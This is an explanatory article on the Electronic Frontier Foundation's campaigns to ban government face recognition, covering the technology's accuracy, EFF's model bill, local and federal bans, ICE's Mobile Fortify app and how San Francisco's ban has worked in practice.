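# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's campaigns against government face recognition

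## Why EFF wants governments to stop using face recognition

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital-rights nonprofit based in San Francisco that works on privacy, free expression and innovation. It had more than 35,000 members in 2021, according to its *Public Comment on Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). Since 2019 it has campaigned for police and all other government bodies in the United States to stop using face recognition, which is software that uses a person's face to identify them, verify their identity or infer something about them. EFF usually calls government use of this software "face surveillance". For private companies, EFF wants a rule requiring consent rather than a ban.

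### How a police search works

A typical search begins with a picture of someone the police cannot name, often a still from a surveillance camera. Software finds the face and reduces it to a set of numbers that summarize its distinguishing features. EFF calls this set a faceprint, and engineers call it a template or an embedding. The software then compares the faceprint with those made from a database of known people's photos, such as mugshots or driver's license photos, and gives each comparison a similarity score. In 2018 EFF cited a Georgetown estimate that these databases included 117 million American adults, about one in two.

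A face recognition search usually produces a list of candidates. The FBI's system, as EFF describes it, returns several possible matches in order of likelihood. An officer looks through them and decides whether any is the person in the picture. Police departments commonly describe a match as a lead, meaning that someone should look for other evidence before making an arrest.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) distinguishes this "investigation" setting from a "lights out" one, in which the computer alone declares a match. The talk comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests vendors' algorithms. The settings use different thresholds, the score below which the system discards a candidate. A lights-out system has a high threshold and returns nothing when no face scores well. An investigative system can have a threshold of zero, so it always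 returns its best candidates, even when the person in the picture is not in the database.

Naming an unknown person in this way is called identification. Verification checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Clustering groups the images of each person in a collection, without necessarily naming anyone. Tracking follows a person from camera to camera. Face analysis is used to guess a trait or mood, such as race or anger. EFF wants the law to cover all five because police could follow an unnamed protester from a rally to a parked car, then get the name from the license plate.

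When police search a stored photo, they start from one incident and one face, while live scanning software checks the face of everyone who walks past a camera against a list. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology reported in 2016 that at least five major US police departments had claimed to run face recognition on live street cameras, bought technology that could do it, or expressed written interest in buying it.

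### The argument, and when it changed

EFF's argument starts with the fact that people show their faces whenever they go outside and cannot replace them after a data breach as they would a password. With enough cameras and face recognition software, a government can cheaply and secretly work out where a person has been and with whom. EFF (2019) contrasted this with older kinds of police misconduct, because people generally know when an officer has assaulted or unjustly detained them, but not when a computer has searched for their face. People who expect surveillance will stay away from protests, places of worship and meetings that they have every right to attend. The software's mistakes also disproportionately harm women and people with darker skin. EFF concludes that no rules can contain these harms, and that governments must stop using face recognition even if the software never makes a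 mistake.

Many people who share EFF's worries don't think governments should stop using face recognition, and EFF did not always call for that either. *Face Off* (Lynch 2018), a long white paper by the EFF lawyer Jennifer Lynch, recommended "concrete and specific technical and legal limits" on police use, but not a ban. EFF's position changed early in 2019, when it backed a permanent ban in San Francisco and moratoria in Washington State and Massachusetts that would last until lawmakers were satisfied on racial impact. That May, a new edition of *Face Off* (Lynch 2019) advised legislators to consider a ban or moratorium on all uses, or at least on the worst, such as real-time tracking. In September, EFF called on Congress for a ban in a one-page handout, *Facial Recognition* (2019). By 2021, EFF was calling the technology "so destructive that government must not use it at all".

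Lynch hardly changed the account of the dangers between the two editions. Their executive summaries match almost word for word until the recommendations. New evidence of harm did not lead EFF to call for a ban, or at least Lynch put no such evidence in the summary. Because the change was in the remedy, the claim that most needs defending is that rules cannot work.

### Exposed faces and mass tracking

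The premise about exposure is sound. In a comparison of biometrics, Grother rates face images as easy to obtain, from social media, weddings, conferences and company websites, and fingerprints and irises as difficult. But the availability of face images weakens part of EFF's case about data theft. EFF points to thieves who took the faceprints of 184,000 travelers from a contractor for US Customs and Border Protection, and to researchers who got past face locks with 3D models. The researchers built those models from Facebook photos, so they didn't need a government database. Their experiment is a better argument against using a face as a password than against police searches.

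The means to track people with face recognition exist, but there is less evidence of wide use. In the April 2020 edition of *Face Off*, EFF conceded that governments did not yet appear to be using face recognition broadly to monitor the public, and emphasized the databases that would make such monitoring possible. Its warning about what governments could do is reasonable, since a city that already owns the cameras needs only software to begin.

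EFF cites *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision on phone location records, in reply to some defenders of face recognition who say that nobody has a right to privacy in a public street. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the decision that people keep some Fourth Amendment protection when they go out in public. This refutes the defenders' claim, but it doesn't justify a ban, because *Carpenter* required police to get a warrant for the records and let them use the records once they had one.

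EFF objects to the searchable record that face recognition creates. A guard watching camera feeds also invades privacy, but forgets most faces and cannot search last month's footage for one of them. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes bans, told AFP (2019) that a ban was "a step backwards for privacy", because software could watch camera feeds that people now watch. His argument does not address the searchable record.

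### Does surveillance keep people away?

EFF relies most on a 2013 study, *Mapping Muslims*, as evidence of the chilling effect. Diala Shamas and Nermeen Arastu wrote it for the Muslim American Civil Liberties Coalition, the CLEAR Project and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund. *Mapping Muslims* examined spying by the New York Police Department, using what Muslims in New York and New Jersey reported about their own lives. As EFF summarizes the findings, people avoided mosques they thought police were watching, changed how they dressed or wore their hair, and kept away from strangers who might be informants. Parents steered their children away from Muslim social and political groups, and shopkeepers turned off Al Jazeera.

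These accounts are specific and believable, and they show that police surveillance can alter ordinary religious life, but not how common the changes were or how the same people would have behaved without the spying. The groups that produced the study also advocated for the people in it, and the fear it describes is largely of informants, not cameras. EFF's other main evidence, a 2016 study of Facebook users, found that people who thought their opinions were unpopular held back criticism of government surveillance. That study concerned internet monitoring, so it too applies to face recognition only by analogy.

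EFF also does not address the problem that a search cannot deter people who don't know about it. If face recognition discourages protest, it must be because people know in general that police have it, and neither study measured the effect of that knowledge.

EFF has stronger evidence that police use face recognition on protesters at all. It says the US Park Police, the Postal Inspection Service and police in New York City, Miami, Pittsburgh and several other places have used the technology to identify people at protests for Black lives. The evidence for an earlier example, from Baltimore in 2015, is weaker because it comes from marketing material. In it, the monitoring company Geofeedia boasted that police had run protesters' social media photos through face recognition and arrested people.

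### Errors and wrongful arrests

Accuracy has improved so much that parts of *Face Off* are out of date. In 2018 Lynch cited FBI testing in which the bureau's own system failed at least 15 percent of the time. An NEC algorithm in NIST's 2024 results missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found when set to allow a false alarm in one search per thousand (ID Tech Wire, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, and ten algorithms returned it as the top match for later photos of him, including one in full profile.

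Grother says that a search will now succeed 100 percent of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality falls within limits. Police cannot count on these conditions. A street camera may capture a face from a distance, and Grother shows that at 32 by 24 pixels two different people can receive a high similarity score, which can produce a false match.

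Face recognition has become more accurate, but its error rates still differ between demographic groups. Grother reports that one verification algorithm, run at a single threshold on men aged 20 to 35, wrongly matched two different men from Eastern Europe about once in 24,000 comparisons and two from West Africa about once in 1,550, some fifteen times as often. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity and notes that they occur even in pristine photos. One possible cause is that developers trained an algorithm on too few faces from a group, and better cameras would not close a gap with that cause. In 2019 NIST found high false positive rates for East Asian as well as African faces, so the gap does not follow skin tone alone.

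Industry groups answer that false match rates are tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm whose false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1 percent. That may be a fair answer for unlocking a phone, but a search makes many comparisons. If a search compares a face separately with each of *N* people in a database, and the false match rate is *f*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 1,000 people of the same group in the database, that chance is about 10 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent, and about 63 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. Operators of large databases set stricter thresholds for this reason, and some search algorithms do not rely on separate comparisons. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that some algorithms did not show the demographic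 gap in searches, and that the most equitable ranked among the most accurate.

EFF's favorite statistic is weaker evidence than NIST's. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender, which EFF calls face analysis. EFF says it showed identification systems misidentifying women of color at more than 40 times the rate of white men, but the study's error rates are a poor measure of how often a mugshot search picks the wrong woman.

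The worst face recognition errors put innocent people in jail. In 2019 a face recognition system matched Nijeer Parks to the suspect in a crime committed 30 miles from where he was. Police arrested him, and he spent ten days in jail before they admitted the mistake. They might have caught the software's error before arresting him if they had checked where he was that day. By October 2021 EFF knew of at least three such arrests, of Parks, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams, all of them Black men. That count is old, and it was a minimum even then, because people can't report a police search they never learn about.

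More accurate software would reduce these arrests and so weaken EFF's argument about errors. But faces would still be exposed and hard to replace, and tracking would become more reliable, which would probably make it more frightening to someone deciding whether to attend a rally. Part of the argument about race would also still apply, because EFF argues that police put more cameras in minority neighborhoods, so even a flawless system would process the people who live there more often than others. EFF's campaign petition therefore demands an end to government use "even if these disparate error rates were addressed". Yet Biometric Update's *EFF launches campaign for local bans on government use of facial recognition* pointed out that the campaign page emphasizes inaccuracy much more than surveillance. That emphasis is risky in a case for a permanent ban, because error rates keep falling.

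### What police gain

ITIF's *Police Tech* (2023) credits face recognition with helping to find missing children and identify known criminals. ITIF's sharpest attack on EFF concerned the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. EFF had opposed comparing images of the rioters with mugshots or driver's license photos. ITIF (2021) thought this indefensible after an attack that led to several deaths, $30 million in damage and many injuries to police officers. This is a hard case for EFF because the crimes were grave and the search would start from pictures of people at the scene, so the argument about tracking everyone has less force. EFF can reply that the same databases and software are also used to identify peaceful demonstrators, but that supports limiting how police use face recognition as much as it supports a ban.

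*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 US cities using 2016 data. The researchers used propensity scores to reweight the data so that cities with the technology resembled cities without it on the traits they could measure. Where police had face recognition, the racial disparity in arrests was greater, with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. The researchers attribute this to the technology, but that is hard to establish from a single year of data, since departments that already had larger racial disparities in arrests may have been quicker to buy it.

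Their other study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), instead links adoption of the technology to lower rates of felony violence and homicide, with no added racial disparity in arrests for violent offenses. It covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in cities that adopted the technology with the change over the same period in cities that had not. Both findings can be true, because arrests for lesser offenses could account for the disparity in the earlier study.

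The homicide result is the best evidence EFF's opponents have, but it is puzzling. Cities that adopted face recognition early saw the largest falls in homicide, even though the software was at its weakest then. Grother shows two algorithms from 2014 failing to match photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which newer algorithms match easily. Police departments may need years to learn to use the tool, or the early adopters may also have been taking other measures against violence that the statistical design did not account for.

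### Rules or a ban

In May 2023 Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson wrote in Scientific American that there was no solid evidence that face recognition improved crime control. In a later article they argued that the problem was how police use the technology, not the technology itself. Those who would regulate face recognition share that premise. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology proposed limiting searches of license photos, and other after-the-fact searches, to serious offenses, on the model of the federal Wiretap Act. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told Congress in testimony to treat the Fourth Amendment as a minimum and add stricter rules (Ferguson 2019).

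EFF's Lynch laid out one of the most detailed plans for regulating face recognition in the 2019 edition of *Face Off*, which lists nine principles for legislators unwilling to pass a ban. Police would need a warrant based on probable cause, and could search only after exhausting other methods. They could not add driver's license photos to criminal databases. The system would log every search, independent bodies would certify its accuracy and oversee its use, and agencies would notify people whose faceprints they held.

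EFF argues that such rules fail in practice because once a government has built the system, thieves will steal the data, employees will misuse it and later officials will find new purposes for it. In its 2021 comment to a Massachusetts commission, EFF also complained that the state's new rules bound only law enforcement agencies and gave people too little power to enforce them in court. The legislature could fix both problems without a ban, though, and a ban that could not be enforced would be just as ineffective.

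*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for EFF, describes a *Washington Post* investigation that gives EFF better support. Police say they treat a match only as a lead, but the *Post* found that officers routinely arrested the most likely match without first doing their own investigation. Officers ignored the rule that mattered most to people like Parks. Advocates of regulation can fairly say that this rule was an internal protocol, not a statute with penalties. But a warrant requirement or an accuracy test would not by itself stop an officer from skipping the investigation that should follow a match. A ban has a practical advantage over such rules because any search breaks it, so nobody has to judge whether a particular search was justified. It still depends on the same police departments to obey it, or on outsiders to find out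 when they don't.

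## The About Face campaign and the law it asks for

EFF launched About Face in November 2019 to persuade city and county governments to ban their own use of face recognition. San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley had already passed such bans that year, so the campaign could offer other places a law with precedents.

The campaign's petition asks for an end to government use of face recognition where the signer lives. Each time 100 people in a city sign, EFF promises to work with local groups to bring the demand to that city's lawmakers. A hundred signatures alone would not put much pressure on a large city's council, but some signers may be willing to attend a council meeting. Many of the local groups belong to the Electronic Frontier Alliance, a network of independent organizations that EFF supports and campaigns with.

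These groups can use a toolkit with media tips and a model bill with blanks for the name of the adopting government. EFF wrote the toolkit for people preparing to meet lawmakers and asks them to report both setbacks and successes. EFF has waived copyright in the bill, so any council can copy the text.

Another digital-rights group, Fight for the Future, had begun a campaign aimed at Congress four months earlier, on July 9. It said that no other national organization had yet asked for federal law to forbid all government use of face recognition (Fight for the Future, 2019). Its deputy director, Evan Greer, compared the moment to a chance to stop governments from ever building nuclear or biological weapons. More than 30 organizations had joined by September (Fight for the Future, *30+ organizations plan grassroots push to ban law enforcement use*, 2019), and nearly 40 by December (Common Dreams,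 2019). EFF was not on the September list.

The two campaigns overlap, since Fight for the Future also helps people write to local lawmakers and EFF also lobbies Congress. A vote in Congress could stop the FBI and the immigration agencies from using face recognition, which no city council can do, but councils have been much more willing to vote for a ban. The groups disagree about businesses. In *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, Fight for the Future's Lia Holland called for a ban in all businesses open to the public, while EFF would require businesses to get consent.

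### The model bill

The bill, EFF's *Ban on government use of face surveillance*, defines face surveillance as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying" someone from their face, or that captures information about a person from their face. The words "semi-automated" and "assists" cover a search that only produces a list of candidates for an officer to check, which matters because police often say that a match is only a lead. The definition also covers software that guesses a person's mood or race without naming them.

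The ban applies to every department of the government that passes it and to anyone acting on that government's behalf, including contractors and vendors. None of them may "obtain, retain, access, or use" a face surveillance system or information that came from one.

The model bill bans obtaining information from a face surveillance system as well as using one. Suppose a detective in a city that has passed the bill emails a still of a robbery suspect to a friend in a neighboring police force, which has face recognition and no ban. The friend runs the search and sends back a name. The detective has broken the law by obtaining the name, because it came from a face surveillance system. A law that only forbade the city to own or operate the software would not cover this, because the search took place on another force's computer. The bill's ban on use alone might not cover it either, since a lawyer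 could argue that only the friend used the system.

Many police forces have no face recognition system of their own and, EFF notes, turn to state agencies, the FBI and fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. A ban on owning the software would change little for these forces.

A rule against asking for a search would cover the detective's email, but it would not cover help that nobody requested. San Francisco police once sent other agencies a bulletin with a photo of an unknown suspect. One agency ran face recognition on the photo, and the San Francisco police used the result. The model bill would cover this case, because it forbids officials to use the information however it reaches them. Berkeley's ordinance also forbids officials to "request" the information, so the detective would break the law there by sending the email, even if the friend never replied.

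### Enforcing it

The model bill bars courts and other official bodies from accepting as evidence a name that police got from an illegal face recognition search, or anything they found by following it up, such as a gun in the suspect's apartment. This gives officers a reason to obey the law, since breaking it could ruin their case. But the clause covers only bodies "subject to the jurisdiction of" the government that passes the law. City councils do not control state criminal courts, so the clause would probably have more force in a state law than in a city ordinance.

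The city must also delete the data once it discovers the violation. Deletion protects the suspect's privacy but could destroy the proof somebody needs to sue, and the model bill does not require the city to keep a log. Berkeley's ordinance requires staff to record any information they receive by accident and include it in the city's annual technology report.

The bill lets any person sue the city for a court order enforcing the ban, whether or not police searched for that person's face. Courts usually want plaintiffs to show an injury, so the bill declares every violation to be one. EFF wants this broad right because it can be extremely hard to identify the people police have searched for, even when a city has plainly broken its law.

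Only people whom officials scanned, or whose information officials obtained, kept or used, can recover damages. Each can recover their actual losses, $1,000, or $100 per violation, whichever is greatest. If the detective's friend had sent back a list of ten candidates, each candidate could arguably claim $1,000.

A city could absorb a $10,000 payment, so the clause on legal costs may matter more. A plaintiff who wins recovers costs and reasonable attorney fees from the city, so a lawyer can afford to take a case worth only $1,000. The bill does not let the city recover its own fees if it wins.

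The bill would also require discipline for the detective, which could mean retraining, suspension or dismissal. It leaves the choice to the city, so a department that welcomed the search's result could settle for retraining.

The model bill contains no exemptions. Read literally, it would stop a city social worker from unlocking a work phone with her face, because the phone verifies who she is. EFF became more flexible about such uses when it looked at the laws cities had passed.

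### Seventeen local bans

EFF lists 17 communities with bans, ten of them in Massachusetts or California. In 2022 EFF compared the wording of the ordinances so that other cities could copy the best parts, but a well-written ban can still fail if police ignore it.

Boston's definition of face surveillance is almost identical to the one in the model bill. Boston and EFF could both have used the earlier laws and bills listed in the model bill's appendix, so the similarity does not prove that Boston copied EFF. Oakland's definition is broader. It includes software that logs characteristics of a person's "face, head, or body" to infer their emotions, associations, expressions or location. Unlike Boston's, it would cover software that followed a man from camera to camera by his build alone. EFF is satisfied that neither definition covers ordinary photography or video.

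EFF found five kinds of exemption in the ordinances, and it tolerates three of them. One lets officials use software to find and blur faces in records before releasing them to the public. The software can do this without making a faceprint, and EFF wants a safeguard like King County's, which bars officials from creating or keeping any face recognition information in the process. Another lets employees unlock work phones with their faces. EFF thinks passwords are safer, but recognizes that some employees would otherwise not lock phones that hold residents' personal information.

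Some ordinances also allow face recognition locks on the doors of restricted government buildings. EFF praises the safeguards in Portland, Maine, where the people authorized to enter must opt in and the city may not process anyone else's data. A lock probably can't fully comply, since it has to process a stranger's face to determine that the person isn't authorized.

EFF opposes exemptions that let police investigating a specific crime use information that another body obtained through face recognition. Twelve of the 17 ordinances have no such exemption. The other five let police use at least some of this information, though a city can limit the exemption, as Boston does, by barring police from asking another agency to run a search.

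Four of the 17 ordinances also make an exception for compliance with the National Child Search Assistance Act, a federal law on missing children. EFF considers the exception unnecessary because the act requires agencies to report information they already have, not to acquire any technology.

No single city had all the enforcement powers that EFF recommends. EFF cited Oakland as its example of the right to sue, San Francisco of attorney fees, Minneapolis of the exclusion of evidence, and Brookline of discipline. It also praised Berkeley for protecting employees who report violations. The model bill lacks that protection, which is a serious gap because a colleague is often the only person who can notice an illegal search.

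### Bans and moratoria

A ban has no end date, while a moratorium lasts until a set date or until lawmakers act again. Lawmakers can still repeal a ban. Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning … and keeps turning* described Virginia lawmakers trying to replace a year-old ban on police use with rules. In practice, supporters of face recognition must pass a law to end a ban, whereas opponents must pass one to keep the technology out after a moratorium with an end date expires.

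California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1215 in October 2019 despite opposition to the bill. The law barred police from using face recognition or other biometric surveillance with body cameras for three years, starting January 1, 2020. EFF (2019) reported that it had already led San Diego to plan to suspend its Tactical Identification System, one of the largest and longest-running local face recognition programs in the country. A later bill, SB 1038, would have made the ban permanent, but the legislature did not pass it, and AB 1215 expired on January 1, 2023.

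That year EFF fought AB 642, a California bill that would have regulated police use of face recognition. Maruccia reports in *EFF calls for action against California's new facial recognition bill* that EFF objected that the bill would give police "sweeping statutory authority" to identify and track people. More than 50 organizations joined EFF in opposing it, including ACLU California Action, which called the bill a "wolf in sheep's clothing".

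EFF rejects regulation in principle, but its objection to AB 642 also depends on a prediction that the bill would do harm. Once AB 1215 was no longer in force, police in a California city without a local ban could use face recognition without AB 642. The bill would have made matters worse only if official approval led more departments to adopt the technology or made a later ban harder to pass. Both are plausible. A cautious police chief, for example, may prefer to wait for clear legal authority. But opposing the bill also had a downside, because AB 642 did not become law and California police were left with neither a statewide ban nor the bill's limits.

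EFF accepts some measures short of a ban. In 2019 it praised two Massachusetts bills that would have imposed a moratorium until the legislature passed a law authorizing government use of face recognition. That law would have had to name the agencies allowed to use it, require audits and set minimum accuracy rates. Massachusetts adopted rules for police instead.

EFF wants a full ban on government use of face recognition in Britain, but it has also asked for a pause there. In August 2026, it and seven other groups signed Open Rights Group's *Letter to Nottinghamshire Police on LFR Aug 2026* (2026), urging the force to halt its plans for live face recognition "at least until Parliament has legislated".

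### The moratorium bill in Congress

Despite its name, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would work much like a ban. Its prohibition on federal use would have no end date, and only another act of Congress could lift it. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) made the same point about the first version, introduced in June 2020. The sponsors also called it a ban in two headlines from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation* (2021) and *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023).

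Senator Edward Markey announced the latest version of the bill on September 25, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that federal agencies would need explicit authorization from Congress to use biometric systems. EFF supports the bill.

Its terms resemble those of EFF's model bill but are broader. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the federal bill would cover systems that identify people by voice or gait as well as by face. Courts could not admit information that agencies collected in violation of it, and both the people affected and state attorneys general could sue. State and local governments would also have to adopt similar moratoria to receive certain federal grants, including police grants. That condition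 could spread restrictions much faster than About Face's city-by-city campaign can.

Some of the sponsors' evidence is old. Their claim that databases hold the faces of nearly half of American adults closely matches the Georgetown estimate that EFF was using in 2018. They also say that algorithms may misidentify Black, Brown and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men, but NIST's tests showed that differences that large depend on the algorithm.

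Congress has not passed any version of the bill. The latest version will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In 2019 the Republican Jim Jordan and the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were among representatives who said they planned to draft a law on face surveillance, but all the sponsors IANS named in 2026 are Democrats.

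### Immigration agents and Mobile Fortify

The sponsors of the moratorium bill cite Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use on the street. An agent points the phone's camera at someone, and the app searches government databases for their face. According to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026), the app then shows biographical details and whether the person has been ordered to leave the country. Agents have also used it on American citizens.

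EFF cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that immigration agents had scanned faces 100,000 times, and a 404 Media report that the technology had misidentified at least one person. These figures do not give an error rate, because a wrong match usually becomes known only if somebody disputes it. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), people cannot opt out of a scan, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years.

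The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, defends the app as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status. A correct match could help a citizen agents stopped by mistake. But the agencies have been slow to explain how they use the app. Sen. Edward Markey sent ICE questions about it in September 2025 and asked for answers by October 2. ICE had not replied when he and other senators wrote again in November, according to his office's *Senator Markey requested answers in September, ICE has not responded*. By then, videos on social media showed agents scanning people's faces, including one in which an agent asked a colleague, "can you do a facial?"

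Markey and three other Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act on February 5, 2026. It would ban immigration officers from acquiring, possessing, accessing or using a biometric surveillance system, or information "derived from a biometric surveillance system operated by another entity" (quoted in Ars Technica, *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use*, 2026). This two-part ban, which is also in EFF's model bill, would stop agents from sending a photo to another agency for a search. Immigration agencies would have to delete the data they had already collected, and individuals and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

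EFF supports the bill even though it would leave the FBI and most police free to use face recognition. In the announcement from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, India McKinney, EFF's director of federal affairs, called immigration enforcement "a great place to start." Congress has not passed this bill either, and it too will lapse in January.

The bill would also cover some local police who work with immigration agents, a provision that has since become more important. In June 2026 Cox obtained an internal Homeland Security document describing a plan to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. Officers would use it to check a person's immigration status by searching hundreds of millions of images. Later that month Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access to ICE's technology.

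A city law that only forbids police to buy face recognition software might not cover an app that ICE provides to them. EFF's model bill would, because it forbids city officers to access any face surveillance system, whoever owns it. But the bill would not stop an ICE agent from using Mobile Fortify in a city that passed it.

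## How San Francisco's ban has worked in practice

San Francisco was the first major US city to ban its own use of face recognition, so its law has a longer record than any other big city's. Supervisor Aaron Peskin wrote it, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. EFF met with lawmakers to argue for the bill, the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, and signed a letter of support from 25 civil society groups. One of the letter's examples was a San Francisco woman whom police pulled from her car at gunpoint because a license plate reader had misread her plate. Although that was a different technology, the officers trusted the computer, as police have done in wrongful face recognition arrests.

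The Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the ordinance on May 14, 2019, with two of its sponsors absent, as EFF reported that day. An amended version passed 10 to 1 on June 4, with only Supervisor Catherine Stefani opposed, and became law without Mayor London Breed's signature. ITIF, the think tank that opposes bans, told Fortune (2019) that "good oversight and proper guidance" could ensure appropriate use. Breed later complained that the law had "hobbled law enforcement". Mission Local (2024), a San Francisco news site, quoted the remark when she was trying to loosen the law.

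### What the ordinance forbids

The ordinance bans face recognition outright. It also requires city departments to get the supervisors' approval before they acquire or use other surveillance technology, such as drones or license plate readers. Most later changes concern the approval rule rather than the ban.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) originally made it illegal for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or information that came from it. EFF's model bill uses the same four verbs, but San Francisco's definition of face recognition is narrower, covering only software that helps identify someone or verify who they are. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that guesses people's moods, though a department would need the supervisors' approval for it. A department that accidentally receives a face recognition result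 does not break the law, provided it didn't ask for the result and logs it in its surveillance report.

The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves from the ordinance when they investigate or prosecute crimes, because California law stops cities from obstructing that work. Each must certify in writing that a particular technology is necessary for it. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, reports 26 exempt technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's, and gives face recognition software as an example for both. A sheriff's investigator may therefore be able to legally run a search that a city police inspector is not allowed to run. The ban also does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port, or private businesses.

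Anyone affected by a violation of the ordinance can sue if the city doesn't correct it within 30 days of receiving written notice. They can seek a court order but not damages, and a plaintiff who wins recovers attorney fees. Protesters sued under the ordinance in October 2020, accusing police of watching demonstrations live through a network of surveillance cameras, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco*.

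The 30-day rule works well enough for a continuing violation, such as a missing document, but poorly for a face recognition search, because the search is over in seconds and the city cannot undo it. The supervisors also removed a clause that would have made it a misdemeanor to knowingly misuse the city's surveillance technology, so the only penalty an officer faces under the ordinance for an illegal search is discipline by the department.

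### Phones, and four words about who issued them

The ban also covered some phones that city employees needed for ordinary work, because the phones came with face recognition for unlocking them. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to let departments keep and buy such devices if the manufacturer installed the feature, the department needs the device for something else, and nobody uses the face recognition. This makes San Francisco stricter than the cities that let employees unlock work phones with their faces.

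The same amendment narrowed the ban itself, which now covers face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" and information obtained from face recognition on such software or devices. Suppose a San Francisco detective asks the police in neighboring Daly City to run a search. Daly City's computer is not a San Francisco product, so a lawyer could argue that the ban does not cover the name it produces. Another lawyer could answer that the detective read the reply on a city computer, and that the rule on accidental results would be pointless if departments could ask for them. San Francisco officers later made requests of this kind. The police department has not relied on the loophole, and its spokesman has said that such requests violate the ordinance. EFF's model bill avoids this weakness in the wording.

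### Searches on other agencies' computers

The first public doubts about compliance arose in September 2020. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that police had charged a suspect with illegally firing a gun after receiving a face recognition match from the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the Bay Area's fusion center. The center's staff had run the search on a photo in a San Francisco police bulletin. Police said they had not asked for the search and had identified the suspect by other means.

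If that account is right, the police may have done nothing illegal, as long as they logged the result. The case is still a problem for the ban, because a department can send a photo to agencies it knows have the software, ask for nothing, and wait. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told the Washington Post that police commonly did this (MacMillan 2024). Evan Sernoffsky, the department's spokesman, called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Boudin's office prosecuted the department's cases, so he was well placed to notice a pattern, but a bulletin contains no record of what the receiving agencies did next. The fusion center's director, Mike Sena, said that his analysts always pass on a hit and would not "just sit on" a lead about a murder suspect.

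EFF filed a public records request asking the police for 11 categories of documents about the gun case, face recognition and the department's relationship with the fusion center. The police produced one document, an email statement to reporters. After EFF filed a formal complaint, the police found 20 more pages, including the bulletin, but no agreement governing their partnership with the center. At the time, the police chief chaired the center's executive board and two San Francisco officers worked there.

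In 2022 the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force, the city body that hears appeals over public records, ruled unanimously that the police had violated state and local records laws in handling the request. It ordered them to search again and respond within five days. The members first voted to refer the matter to the city's Ethics Commission as a "willful failure" to comply, then withdrew that vote because they could not tell which official to name. The ruling does not establish whether police broke the ban, which the missing records might have shown.

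The police provided better evidence of violations in a 2023 report to the supervisors, which disclosed five requests for face recognition searches. MacMillan later described the requests in the Post. Two officers had asked a fusion center to help identify suspects in a robbery, an aggravated assault and a stabbing in 2020 and 2021, and one of them had also asked the Daly City police about a stabbing suspect. Sernoffsky told the Post that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. Internal investigators examined all five. The department faced no consequences from the city, and Sernoffsky would not say whether it had disciplined the officers.

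According to the police, none of the five searches returned a match, so nobody went to jail because of a mistaken one. That is reassuring about those suspects but less so about the ban, which the officers broke by asking for the searches.

### What the records leave out

In Austin, Texas, which adopted its ban in 2020, the Post found at least 13 searches. Police in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview AI's search engine, ran them and sent Austin officers the results. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for at least seven others. Some searches appeared to produce hits. One Austin officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photos, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Austin's resolution forbids city employees to use "information obtained" from face recognition, which covers results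 sent by another department. The officers seem to have ignored the resolution or not known about it.

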